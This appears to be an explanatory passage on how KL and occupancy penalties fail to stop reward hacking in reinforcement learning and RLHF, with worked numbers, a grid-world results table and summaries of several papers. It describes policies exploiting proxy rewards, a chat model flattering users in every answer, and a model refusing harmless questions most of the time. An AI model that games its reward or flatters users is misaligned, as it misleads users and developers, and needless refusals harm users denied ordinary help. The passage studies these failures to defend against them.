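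Let J be a policy's proxy reward and D its distance from the frozen policy. The penalized score is J − λD. For the desired policy to beat the frozen one, λ has to be below

(J_desired − J_frozen) / D_desired.

If the exploiting policy is further away than the desired one, then for the desired policy to beat it, λ has to be above

(J_exploiting − J_desired) / (D_exploiting − D_desired).

(The paper prints the second condition with the inequality reversed, apparently by mistake.)

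Suppose the frozen, desired and exploiting policies earn proxy rewards of 10, 14 and 30, and the last two are at distances of 2 and 4 from the frozen policy. For the desired policy to score highest after the penalty, λ must be below 2 to beat the frozen policy and above 8 to beat the exploiting one, so no λ works. If the exploiting policy were at a distance of 20, any λ between about 0.9 and 2 would work. The penalty can favor the desired policy over the exploiting one only if the exploiting policy is far enough from the frozen policy to offset its extra reward.

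The researchers checked ten training runs in each of four grid worlds. In one of them, Rocks and Diamonds, the agent should collect diamonds, but a switch greatly increases the proxy reward for rocks. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the desired policy ranked first for at least one value of λ. "Softmax" policies choose higher-valued actions more often, and "mostly greedy" policies take the action that looks best, except when they explore randomly 5% of the time.

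| | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, √χ² | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax, KL | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly greedy, √χ² | 60 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Mostly greedy, KL | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

This is a problem for occupancy penalties, but the test only ranks policies that already exist. Training with the penalty might find a fourth policy that improves on the frozen one without using the exploit. Laidlaw and colleagues got a large improvement in their own tomato world. The answer also depends a lot on how the policies choose actions, as the differences between the softmax and mostly greedy rows show.

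Opryshko and colleagues propose judging each new experience by what the agent would learn from it. Their method trains one copy of the agent with the experience and one without, scores both using the agent's current estimate of reward, and discards the experience if learning from it lowers the score. In these four worlds and three simulated robot tasks, the method did about as well as training on the true reward. But it requires initial data without exploits, and if the agent has already learned to value an exploit, the method may not discard experiences that use it.

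### When the original model has the flaw

The guarantee from Laidlaw and colleagues is relative to the original policy. For a developer who wants to remove a flaw, doing no worse than the original isn't enough.

At the RLHF optimum, the odds between two answers equal the original model's odds multiplied by exp(difference in reward/β). Suppose a model refuses a harmless question 90% of the time, but people prefer a helpful answer to a refusal by 3:1. If the reward reflects this preference exactly and β is 1, the odds of a refusal fall only from 9:1 to 3:1. The model still refuses 75% of the time, even though the reward is correct, because it is kept close to the original. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that this bias comes from using a reference model at all, and that replacing KL with another divergence can't remove it.

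Lowering β to 0.1 would almost eliminate the refusals, but it would also magnify mistakes in the reward, because β controls the strength of both the correction and the errors. If the reward model overrates one answer by 0.5, the error multiplies that answer's odds by 1.6 when β is 1 and by 148 when β is 0.1.

The penalty is weakest against an exploit that the original model already uses often. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that if two outputs are equally likely under the original, which one training favors depends only on the proxy reward. A chat model that flatters users in half its answers can start flattering them in every answer while diverging from the original by only ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

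Conditioning has the same weakness. In the earlier example with three answers, suppose A is an exploit that the reward mistakes for a good answer. The smallest correction then doubles its probability, from 0.3 to 0.6. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a case where training without a penalty reduced the share of exploits among the accepted answers. A penalty with a β of 0.3 canceled that benefit, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. In another setup without a penalty, exploits took over completely, so removing the penalty isn't safe either.

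Even an original that imitates trustworthy people may be a poor reference. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study an idealized predictor of human behavior that, in unfamiliar situations, assigns some probability to actions the people would never take. Suppose it assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the people starting to follow some simple strategy that exploits the reward. A policy that always follows this strategy has a KL divergence from the predictor of at most ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, however long it continues. Over 100,000 tokens, that is 0.00014 nats per token. The policy's KL divergence from the people themselves is infinite, because they would never follow the strategy. Cohen and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in a fine-tuned language model, with results they call bad but not catastrophic.

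Improving the reward addresses the problem more directly than tightening the KL limit. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that with a tighter limit, training still maximizes the same faulty reward, only over a smaller set of models.

A developer can also change the reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes training in stages and resetting the reference to the current model after each stage. This produced higher true reward than a fixed reference, even when the penalty for moving away from the fixed reference weakened over time. The two methods would lead to the same model if every stage reached its optimum. The researchers think resets work better because they keep training near answers that the reward model has scored accurately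 so far. If an earlier checkpoint lacks the flaw, a developer could use it as the reference instead.
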